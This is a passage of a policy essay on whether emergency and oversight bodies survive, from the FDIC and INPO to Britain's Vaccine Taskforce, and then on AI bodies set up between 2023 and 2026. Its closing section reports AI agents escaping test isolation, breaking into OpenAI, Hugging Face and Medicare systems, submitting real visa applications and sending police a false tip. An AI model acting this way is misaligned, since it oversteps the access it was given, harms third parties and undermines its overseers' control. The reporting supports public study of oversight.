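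Later in 1990 Congress gave the arrangement a second legal basis. The Oil Pollution Act required citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and for Cook Inlet, further west, and made approval of the industry's spill plans depend on the industry funding the councils. So the council doesn't need Congress to vote it money each year, and the companies have a legal reason to keep paying.

In quiet years the council reviews spill plans, monitors the terminal and publishes its findings. Alyeska's *Valdez Operations Overview* (2026) reports that the terminal loaded 200 tankers in 2025, or more than one every two days, so the council has plenty to monitor.

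The council has had some influence on those plans. In early 1990 the group, then known as RCAC, reported that Alyeska had made major revisions to its spill plan that incorporated the group's comments. The Sound has not had another spill of that size. In the Peninsula Clarion, Donna Schantz, the council's executive director, cited strong state laws as a major reason. Tankers now also have double hulls and tug escorts. Much of the evidence for the council's influence comes from the council itself, including the interviews with its founders in PWSRCAC's *Stories of a Citizens Council* (2015). The council can only advise, so even its good recommendations may have no effect.

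The obvious criticism is that the council depends on money from the company it criticises. Alyeska can't choose the council's members or edit its reports, but it is the other party in every renegotiation. Funding has grown from $2 million a year to just over $4 million, but with inflation since 1990, the original sum would be worth about $4.9 million today. The council's funding may therefore have fallen in real terms, much as the US preparedness grants did. The pipeline's business is also shrinking. The terminal loaded 159 million barrels in 2025, less than half its yearly average since 1977, and a company with falling income has more reason to bargain hard.

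### Bank premiums and bank failures

About 4,000 American banks closed in 1933 alone. That June, Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to repay people whose bank failed. A temporary fund opened in January 1934 and covered up to $2,500 for each depositor. Congress extended it twice and made the system permanent in August 1935.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve banks provided the FDIC's first $289 million, which it had repaid by 1948. Since then its money has come from premiums paid by insured banks and interest on those premiums. The 1935 law set the premium at one-twelfth of 1% of deposits a year, so a bank with $12 million in deposits paid $10,000. Congress doesn't vote the FDIC a yearly budget, so it could not close the agency the way it closed the Bureau of Mines, by denying an appropriation.

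The FDIC examines banks continually and gets regular practice with failures. Nine insured banks failed in 1934, and a few failed in most years from the 1940s to the 1970s. Each time, the staff have to value the bank's assets, look for a buyer and make sure depositors can get their money, often over a single weekend. Closing a small bank is useful practice for closing a larger one, but it doesn't prepare them for everything. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and the government had to use a special exception to protect them.

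Industry funding can also follow a cycle of neglect in quiet years and panic in a crisis. From 1996 to 2006, the law stopped the FDIC from charging most banks premiums because its insurance fund was above the target of 1.25% of insured deposits. Banks were profitable then and could easily have paid. No insured bank failed between mid-2004 and early 2007, and the FDIC's staff shrank to well under half its early-1990s size. After the financial crisis hit, the fund fell to almost $21 billion below zero by the end of 2009, and the FDIC had to make banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

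Independent funding didn't keep every post filled either. When the FDIC reviewed the 2023 failure of Signature Bank, it found that an average of about 40% of the jobs in its New York group for examining large banks had been vacant or temporarily filled since 2020.

Of the four, the FDIC has the strongest evidence that it had an effect. No depositor has ever lost insured money, and people have little reason to rush to withdraw a deposit they know is safe. The fall from 4,000 bank closures to nine exaggerates its effect, since the government had already closed many of the weakest banks and put money into others. Economists' main criticism is that deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks. Depositors stop checking whether their bank is sound, and until 1993 a reckless bank paid the same premium rate as a careful one.

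### The computer emergency teams

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. By a common estimate, it hit about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then on the internet. The people working out how to stop it had trouble reaching one another, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency asked Carnegie Mellon University to set up a team that anyone could contact in the next emergency. It became the CERT Coordination Center.

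The center had regular work between major emergencies. People reported 132 incidents to it in 1989, about 10,000 in 1999 and more than 137,000 in 2003, the last year for which it published a count. Most were small, but handling them gave the staff daily practice and an up-to-date list of contacts at universities, network operators and software companies. Researchers who found security flaws could also report them to the center, which told the software's maker and later published a warning.

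In the early 1990s, many system administrators complained that the center published flaws too late, or not at all, while software companies put off repairs. Some began publishing flaws themselves on a mailing list called Bugtraq. In 2000 the center announced that it would normally publish after 45 days, whether or not the company had fixed the flaw. INPO never faced this kind of pressure, because nobody outside the industry could inspect a reactor and publish the results.

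In 1989 another worm spread through a network that NASA used, and response teams in different countries struggled to coordinate. The next year several of them founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. Members pay fees and vouch for new applicants, and FIRST could keep operating if any one of them left. Politics still affects it, however, and it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022.

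Nobody has measured how much harm the CERT Coordination Center or FIRST has prevented. The best evidence that they are useful is that many governments and companies have copied the model and teams keep paying to belong.

### The CVE funding scare

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. Before it began in 1999, two security companies could use different names for the same flaw, and a customer might not realise that both warnings called for the same repair. More than 400 organisations now assign the numbers, but one non-profit company, MITRE, runs the catalogue, and only the US government funds it.

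On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. Security specialists protested at once, and that night the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract for eleven months. CISA later said the problem had been administrative and that funding had never been short. If so, the danger may have been smaller than it looked, but an administrative problem at one agency had still put a worldwide service in doubt.

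Users then began to look for alternatives. Some CVE board members announced a foundation that would raise money from several sources, and the European Union opened its own database in May. More databases make the system less dependent on the US government, but they could also bring back the confusion over names that CVE was meant to end.

### Money, work or users?

The table compares these bodies with three others, which are less successful. "Independent money" here means money from outside the yearly government budget.

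| Body | Independent money | Regular work | Users who would soon miss it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Utilities, their insurer | Still active |
| Prince William Sound council | Yes | Yes | Local communities | Still active |
| FDIC | Yes | Yes | Bank customers | Still active |
| CERT Coordination Center | Mostly no | Yes | Software makers, security teams | Still active, with a narrower role |
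| CVE catalogue | No | Yes | Anyone who repairs software | Contract nearly expired in 2025 |
| Marine Spill Response Corporation | Yes | Yes | Tanker owners | Still active, but research faded |
| Savings and loan insurance fund | Yes | Yes | Savers | Abolished in 1989 |
| Eight state deposit insurance funds | Yes | Yes | Bank customers | All stopped by about 1930 |

The CERT Coordination Center has relied mostly on federal money since 1988, so a body can evidently last without independent funding. But relying on a single government funder leaves a body exposed to one decision or mistake.

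Users seem to matter more than the other two factors. The same administration that left the White House pandemic office empty for about a year extended the CVE contract within a day. Thousands of companies needed CVE that week, while hardly anyone needed the pandemic office. The cases also differ in other ways, such as that renewing a contract is easier than rebuilding an office.

The Marine Spill Response Corporation is a better comparison, because one of its functions lasted and another didn't. Oil companies founded it after the Exxon Valdez spill to keep ships and crews ready and to pay for research into better ways of cleaning up oil. US law requires tanker owners to arrange spill response in advance, so they need the ships and crews every time a tanker sails, but nobody needed better technology until the next huge spill. The corporation still has the ships, but the Deepwater Horizon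 commission wrote that the promises of research money "were soon forgotten as memories dimmed". The same companies were meant to pay for both, so industry money seems to have lasted where somebody was using what it paid for.

The effect of regular work is hard to separate from the effect of having users, since most of the work is done for them. Regular work probably matters more for a body's ability to do its job than for its survival. A deposit insurer, for example, could keep collecting premiums for years after its staff had forgotten how to close a bank.

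### The deposit funds that failed

Like CEPI and the TSA, these four institutions are well known partly because they survived. If 90% of such bodies had regular users, and users made no difference to survival, four survivors would still all have regular users about 66% of the time ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). Testing whether users helped therefore requires looking at the bodies that failed as well.

Between 1908 and 1917, mostly in response to the banking panic of 1907, eight US states set up deposit insurance funds, which collected premiums from banks and repaid the depositors of failed banks. The funds had independent money, regular work and many users, but all eight had stopped working by about 1930. Most insured small banks in farming states, and when crop prices fell after the First World War, too many of those banks failed together for the rest to cover the losses.

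The closest comparison with the FDIC is the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which Congress created in 1934 to insure deposits at savings and loan associations. It charged premiums and had decades of experience, and millions of savers relied on it. In the 1980s high interest rates and then bad property loans ruined many of its members, and by the end of 1986 it owed more than it had. Closing the bankrupt associations quickly would have been cheaper, but the fund couldn't afford it. The industry's trade association lobbied against a large rescue because healthy members would have had to pay for it. Congress approved less than the Treasury had wanted, and the losses grew. In 1989 Congress abolished both the fund and the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which ran it. Taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion.

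Of these ten deposit insurers, only the FDIC survived, although all ten had the three features. The list isn't complete (a federal fund for credit unions, created in 1970, has also lasted), but it shows that the features don't guarantee survival. The FDIC had two advantages over the state funds, because it insured banks across the country and could borrow from the Treasury when its own money ran out. So the best-known example of independent funding depends on the government in a real disaster.

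The savings and loan case also shows how users can preserve a service without saving the body that provides it. Congress could not let savers lose their money, so it moved their insurance to the FDIC.

### Does industry money buy a tame body?

An industry that pays for its own oversight body may expect leniency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has raised this concern about INPO. But INPO's board rarely overrules its staff, according to StoneTurn's summary of Rees, and the Peach Bottom case shows that INPO could act against a member. The utilities had a reason to allow this because each stood to lose from an accident at another.

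The oil industry is a less successful example. For years the American Petroleum Institute both wrote offshore safety standards and lobbied against regulation that would cost its members money. Industry representatives told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The Interior Department used the same standards in its own rules, which weakened the government's regulation too.

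The commission wanted the industry to create a body like INPO, separate from the institute. Instead, the institute and other industry groups formed the Center for Offshore Safety. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the center has improved companies' safety management and spread good practice, but has fallen short in collecting the data needed to judge offshore safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016) recounts that the National Academies were still calling for an independent organisation with no lobbying role that year. They suggested the center could become one, with compulsory membership for companies working in the Gulf of Mexico. Its director told the same journal, in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, "We'd love for everybody to be a member."

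Who pays seems to matter less than what the payer controls. Banks can't refuse to pay FDIC premiums, and Alyeska can't appoint the members of the council it funds. Where an industry can choose whether to join, how much to give and who runs the body, its money is less dependable and the body has more reason to go easy on it.

Several companies that plan to build new kinds of reactor have hesitated to join INPO, which will test how far its system depends on goodwill. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know what the NRC would require. Many of these companies have no operating plant, so a higher insurance premium is not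 yet much of a threat.

The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned against relying on industry in this way, and thought a government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of access to offshore oil. The NRC could set a similar condition for new reactor companies while they still need its permission to operate and before it reduces its inspections of them.

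## Should every emergency body be made to last?

INPO and the FDIC guard against dangers that will exist as long as there are reactors and banks. Other institutions built in an emergency can finish their task, and keeping them open afterwards ties up money that the next emergency could use and staff who are often the people other departments most want back. A body that has finished its task also tends to find new work, as the Australian Wheat Board did.

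Emergency bodies also take shortcuts. The UN's Ebola mission got ten exemptions from ordinary administrative rules, and Britain's Vaccine Taskforce negotiated each purchase individually instead of using a standard procurement process. Such shortcuts are easy to defend when people are dying and the body will soon close, but much harder to defend in a permanent office.

A survival study would probably count both of these bodies, and the US council that dealt with the Year 2000 computer problem, as terminations. But their governments closed them more or less on purpose, and what happened to their work afterwards varied a good deal.

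### The Year 2000 council

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett wrote to Bill Clinton to complain that nobody was leading the national effort to fix this. Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order, with John Koskinen in charge. The council coordinated the work, while departments, states and companies repaired their own systems.

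The council's Information Coordination Center watched for failures around the clock from 30 December to 3 January. The council then stayed open to see whether computers would handle 29 February, and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

Very little had gone wrong. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), a January interview, Koskinen argued that the repairs had worked and that the lack of major failures didn't mean the problem had been trivial. Sceptics pointed to countries that had spent far less and also had few failures. Those countries may have relied less on computers, or benefited from fixes that software companies had already made for American customers. Either way, the council existed to meet a deadline that had passed, which is a good reason to close it.

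Most of the practical knowledge was in the departments rather than the council. The people who had repaired a department's payroll system still worked there, and the department kept its contingency plans. The government did give up a centre that could collect reports of computer failures from across the country and abroad. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security set up a computer emergency team, which gives some reason to think Washington closed the centre too soon. But the FBI already had a unit for attacks on computer networks in 2000, and a centre designed for one weekend would have needed different staff to handle such attacks.

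### The UN's Ebola mission

The UN created its Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone faster than WHO and local responders could manage. The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, promised from the start to disband it once the disease no longer posed "a grave threat" in those countries. The mission supplied vehicles and aircraft, and gave each country an Ebola Crisis Manager, a senior official who dealt with the government on behalf of all the UN agencies.

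The UN began planning UNMEER's closure in February 2015. The United Nations (2016) later reported that people on the ground resisted because they feared donors would take the closure as a sign that the outbreak was over. The UN still closed the Mali office in March, the Liberia office in May and the last two on 31 July. That day, UNMEER (2015) reported that Guinea had recorded only one case in nine days, but that Sierra Leone still listed more than 500 people as contacts of a single patient.

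WHO took over the leadership and the senior staff. This was awkward because many people had seen the mission's creation as a rebuke to WHO for mishandling the early response (Associated Press, 2015). The heads of the UN agencies insisted that the Crisis Managers stay on for a while under WHO. Other UN missions took the remaining equipment, which had cost $19.2 million and was by then worth about half that. The UN donated 359 used vehicles to governments and aid organisations. Officials approved the transfer of nearly 22,000 consumable items only after the mission had disposed of them.

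The handover seems to have worked, since responders quickly contained the small flare-ups that all three countries had later. The people interviewed for the UN's report valued the mission's leadership and logistics but thought it did less well when it tried to run technical work that other agencies knew better. It was also slow to find staff, partly because the UN Secretariat had no list of suitable specialists.

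The report recommended a lighter structure next time, built on agencies already in the country, and did not recommend keeping a mission on standby. The UN began to write standing administrative rules for emergencies so that a future mission wouldn't have to request the same exemptions. Such rules are an inexpensive way to keep what a temporary body has learned. The findings are not fully independent. Lupel and Snyder (2017) explain in *The Mission to Stop Ebola* that the International Peace Institute carried out the study in partnership with Ban's own office.

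The Democratic Republic of the Congo offers a partial test of the lighter model. In May 2019 the UN appointed an emergency Ebola coordinator who already held a senior post in its peacekeeping mission there, but the outbreak was by then nearly ten months old.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

Britain set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to buy vaccines that did not yet exist. The taskforce put the chance that any one candidate would prove safe and effective at 5% to 10%, according to *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, so it signed deals for seven. If each had a 10% chance and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would work was

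$$1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$$

If each of the seven vaccines had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was only about 30%. By the time of the review, Britain had approved six of the seven. On 8 December 2020 it became the first country to give an approved COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial.

By 2022 buying vaccines had become routine, but the government still had to manage deals from December 2021 for 114 million more doses, for use in 2022 and 2023. In October 2022 it made vaccine supply a permanent function of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), where the taskforce's staff were to join a new directorate (Markson, 2022, *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency*). The Office for Life Sciences, which two departments share, took over building up British vaccine manufacturing.

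The contracts and many of the people had a clear new home, but the taskforce's advice did not. In December 2020 the taskforce had sent the government recommendations for future pandemics, which ministers never published, according to The Press and Journal. They included a national vaccine agency to look after manufacturing and supply chains. In February 2024 the head of UKHSA, Jenny Harries, told a committee of MPs that she hadn't previously seen the recommendations, The BMJ reported. By then, her agency had been doing the taskforce's main job for sixteen months.

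In November 2022, Kate Bingham, the taskforce's first chair, accused the government of "dismantling" what she had built (Woodcock, 2022, *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK ‘dismantling’ systems for fighting future pandemics*). The Independent reported that a House of Lords committee later wrote of "troubling concerns" about Britain's capacity to make vaccines and cited the sale of the Vaccines Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, an Oxfordshire plant built partly with public money.

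Closing the taskforce can't explain all of this. The government sold the plant in spring 2022, while the taskforce was still open, and the recommendations had gone unpublished for nearly two years before the handover. Keeping the taskforce open longer might not have changed either outcome. The government was also still investing in manufacturing. In June 2022 it agreed a partnership with Moderna, which was to open a research and manufacturing centre in Britain.

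A senior official, Alexandra Jones, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the taskforce had been a temporary unit and that UKHSA and two departments now shared its duties. UKHSA says it has kept the expertise. Neither statement shows that the three bodies could repeat what the taskforce did in 2020. Only a joint exercise would give much indication of whether they could.

The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published her report on vaccines in April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, she praised the "temporary taskforces" and asked the government to plan for setting up new ones quickly. She also wanted a standing panel of experts to oversee preparedness, and warned that the country must not let its capability "wither". The prime minister, Starmer (2026), acknowledged the same day that investment in manufacturing and research still needed work. Hallett's support for temporary taskforces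 is consistent with her call for lasting capability, because a team of negotiators can disband if the laboratories, factories and trial networks it relied on stay in use.

### The authority that Queensland kept

In the summer of 2010–11, floods and then a cyclone damaged much of the Australian state of Queensland. Ministers introduced a bill for a Queensland Reconstruction Authority on 15 February 2011, and parliament passed it two days later. The law had a two-year sunset clause, which Nicholls (2011) took as recognition that the authority was meant to speed up rebuilding.

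The rebuilding took longer than two years. As the first end date approached, a new government from the other main party considered splitting the authority's work among departments. Local councils objected because they relied on it for help repairing roads and bridges. About $5 billion of a $12 billion programme had been spent by then, according to Hemsley. The government extended the authority's sunset clause to June 2014, and later to June 2015.

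Unfinished work and worried councils explain those extensions, but not the state's decision in March 2015 to make the authority permanent. Cyclone Marcia had struck weeks earlier, and the party that had founded the authority had just returned to power. The Guardian's *Queensland to create permanent disaster recovery agency* (2015) reported that the deputy premier, Jackie Trad, argued that climate change would bring more frequent and more extreme disasters. The government had come to treat reconstruction as a service the state would always need rather than as one large job.

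This seems a sound reason, since a state that has a serious flood or cyclone every few years rarely finishes one repair programme before the next begins. But it doesn't show that the authority rebuilds roads better than ordinary departments would. The authority's job has also grown well beyond repairing the damage of 2011. According to the Queensland Reconstruction Authority's *Governance*, amendments in 2019 and 2024 gave it responsibilities for all hazards and for leading resilience policy.

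### The democratic objection

Founders who make a body hard to close also limit what later voters can decide. Thomas Jefferson made a general form of this argument to James Madison in 1789. He thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasted about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that long. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because repeal has to get past so many obstacles that a law can last without majority support.

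The objection is stronger for laws made in an emergency, because legislators pass them quickly and with little information. If founders then protect the new body from later governments, a choice made in two days could remain in force for decades. Higgs's ratchet is a further reason for concern when the body also has coercive powers.

Madison replied to Jefferson that one generation can also do things that benefit the next, such as borrowing to win a war, and may fairly expect it to share the cost. The same argument applies to recurring risks. People who will be harmed by a pandemic in twenty years can't vote on this year's laboratory budget, and today's voters give politicians little credit for preparing. Leaving each government entirely free to run down the laboratories is unfair to those later voters too.

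But this reply is a reason to keep a capacity, not to make any particular agency impossible to close. Elected successors should be able to close an emergency body if they do so openly and say who will do its work. The White House pandemic office lost its whole staff without a vote to close it, so the public had no clear decision to judge.

### Sunset clauses with a review

A sunset clause with a mandatory review is meant to satisfy both sides. The law sets an end date for the body and requires a review before then, and the body closes unless the legislature votes to renew it. Its supporters therefore have to assemble a majority to keep it, whereas normally its critics would need one to abolish it.

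Texas has used this method since 1977. A commission made up mainly of legislators reviews most state agencies about every twelve years. It often recommends changes, and most agencies survive. In 2017, however, legislative leaders deadlocked over unrelated bills, so the legislature adjourned without renewing the board that licenses doctors, even though hardly anyone wanted to abolish it. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

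Renewal can also be too easy. Congress put end dates on sixteen surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required a vote in the House of Commons every six months, but MPs could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole, and the first debate lasted ninety minutes. Few MPs would have voted in the middle of a pandemic to scrap all the powers, including those that helped hospitals.

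The time between renewal votes matters a good deal. Suppose a body's supporters have a 95% chance of winning each vote. If the body needs renewing every two years, they must win ten votes for it to last twenty years, which gives it about a 60% chance. With a vote every ten years, they need only two wins, and the chance rises to about 90%. There may also be little new evidence to review when votes are frequent, because a rare disaster will seldom have tested the body since the previous review.

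Good staff start looking for other jobs a year or so before an end date, so a body can lose much of its ability even if the legislature renews it. The date may also fall when a fair assessment is difficult. Queensland made its final decision just after a cyclone, when closing the authority would have looked reckless. A review after ten calm years might have gone the other way on the same evidence. Problems like these may partly explain why sunset clauses made no clear difference to survival among the New Deal bodies.

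A better clause would let legislators shrink the body or hand over its work, as well as renew or close it. It would require outside auditors to run an exercise before the vote. It could also name another organisation to receive the staff, records and contracts if the legislature failed to act, so that a deadlock over an unrelated issue wouldn't destroy the capacity by accident.

### A test for choosing

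Whether to keep an emergency body depends on whether the hazard will return, whether people could rebuild the body's expertise in time, and whether another organisation can maintain that expertise in the meantime. The table applies these criteria to the four cases.

| Body | Will the hazard return? | Could the skill be rebuilt in time? | Can another body hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 council | Not in the same form | Yes, because the date is known years ahead | Yes, departments' own computer staff |
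| UN Ebola mission | Yes | Doubtful, because outbreaks grow faster than the UN hires | Yes, if WHO is strong enough |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Yes | Yes for negotiators, no for factories | Yes for supply, less clearly for manufacturing |
| Queensland Reconstruction Authority | Yes, every few years | Hardly, because disasters overlap with repairs | Possibly, but councils would have to deal with several departments |

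"In time" means within the hazard's warning time. In September 2014 WHO's Ebola team estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling about every 24 days. At that rate, an outbreak grows nearly eightfold while a mission spends ten weeks finding its staff. The Vaccine Taskforce had more time, because nobody could use a vaccine until trials had finished. It had its first deal within about six weeks and all seven by mid-November. A vaccine factory takes years to build, so a government that waits until the next pandemic to start one will probably be too late.

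The taskforce shows why it is better to apply the test to each part of a body's work than to the body as a whole. Where the answers are mixed, a small core team may be enough. Suppose such a team costs £5 million a year and a pandemic that needs it comes once in thirty years. Ignoring interest, the team pays for itself if it saves more than £150 million in each pandemic. That is about 3% of the £5.2 billion the Treasury agreed for the taskforce's programme in July 2020.

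If another organisation is to preserve an emergency body's skill, it should receive the body's contracts and unpublished advice as well as its duties, and a named person should be responsible for the contracts and advice. WHO received UNMEER's senior staff along with its job. When UKHSA took over the taskforce's job, UKHSA's head had not seen the taskforce's recommendations.

Even the Year 2000 problem will have a successor on 19 January 2038, when many older systems will reach the latest time they can store. These systems count time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a form that can't go above $2^{31} - 1$. Koskinen's council, which Clinton created less than two years before the Year 2000 deadline, didn't need to stay open for 38 years to deal with this, but governments will have to decide in good time whether they need another one.

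## The AI bodies set up between 2023 and 2026

In April 2023 the British government announced its first AI body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding and a design based on the Vaccine Taskforce. No AI system had caused a disaster, but ministers were reacting to the rapid progress of models such as GPT-4, released a month earlier, and to warnings about what later models might do.

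American and European bodies followed in 2023 and 2024, also before any serious accident. A second group appeared in 2026, mostly after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or filling in web forms.) The table lists the main bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | Began | Legal basis | Can it compel a company? | End date |
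|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Part of a government department | No | None |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | 2023 | Part of a Commerce Department agency | No | None |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | Yes | None |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | July 2026 | Executive order | No | None announced |
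| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | President's announcement and a charter | Not by itself | Report due February 2027 |
| Justice Department AI task force | November 2026 | The department's own decision | Only through the courts | None announced |

Of these bodies, only the AI Office has powers that legislators wrote specifically to cover AI developers. A later government could close any of the others without a legislative vote.

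### Britain's institute

The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The November change mattered more because it turned a temporary team into a standing one. The Conservative government promised to maintain the institute's funding for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

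The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and researches how to make AI safer. No statute establishes it, and it relies on developers to give it access.

A Labour government took office in July 2024 and kept the institute, but in February 2025 it changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the Home Office. Much of its technical work already dealt with these dangers, so the change probably affected the official mission more than most staff's daily work.

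The institute did not shrink either. In 2025 it received about £66 million a year and had more than a hundred technical staff. By then its start-up money had become something close to base funding, which many institutions built in an emergency never get.

### The American institute

In November 2023, the US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, far less than the British body had. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. The institute survived because the department had created it separately, but its director left the next month.

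In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented this as a move away from regulation. The centre would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and would assess foreign AI systems. It kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

By October 2026 it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change seems mostly presentational, since Trump has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

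An executive order of 2 June 2026 probably matters more to the centre than either new name. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify. NIST, the centre's parent, is only consulted on the scheme's design. CAISSI and the NSA both carry out the tests, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent. So the centre has kept its main work but now shares it with a much larger agency, which makes the key decision.

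Whether these two institutes survived depends on how a study defines an ending. Greasley and Hanretty count a new name as an ending, and by that rule the British body ended three times in its first two years and the American one twice in its first three. Lewis would probably have counted both as alive throughout. A new name can also cause practical trouble. For example, the 2026 bill that would give the American centre a statutory basis uses the name it had in 2025.

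### The break-ins of 2026

To test how well their agents can hack, developers give them practice targets in a closed environment. In July 2026, during such tests at OpenAI, the company's models got round the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that, by Hugging Face's account, the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials.

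Other cases soon came to light. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory.

Some of the incidents involved no hacking. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

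The known damage was small. Most of the break-ins did not expose personal data, and the State Department said its systems had not been compromised. Governments had more reason to complain about how late they heard about the break-ins. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only because the Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that independent researchers found some breakouts before the companies disclosed them.

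These delays had different causes. OpenAI waited to complete its internal investigation and later apologised for not sharing its early findings. Anthropic's model sent the false tip in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened OpenAI's delay. It would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part.

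After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the nearest thing the US had to a public investigator, had been without members since January 2025.

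### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle deals with a different problem, and its origins predate the Hugging Face breach. AI models had become good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders only if somebody repairs the flaws before attackers use them. The June executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for such flaws with the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, verify reported ones, and help decide which to repair first.

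In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It appears to be the clearinghouse from the June order, opened about two weeks late.

Taking part is voluntary. The order sets aside no money for the clearinghouse and, like the bill on the AI standards centre, depends on Congress to provide some. But Gold Eagle should at least have plenty to do in quiet years, because people will go on finding flaws in software.

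Gold Eagle is an AI incident-response body only in a loose sense. It deals with flaws that AI can find in ordinary software, rather than AI systems that do things nobody asked for. If an agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, Gold Eagle might help repair the flaw the agent had used, but somebody else would have to find out why the agent left its test environment.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

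On 29 September the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, a voluntary pledge that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Trump has called it "morally binding", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

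Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries as members.

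All four leaders already have demanding jobs, and neither Fortune nor Ruberry mentions a budget or staff for the Force itself. It can draw on its members' departments while they are interested, which makes it quick to start but also easy to neglect later.

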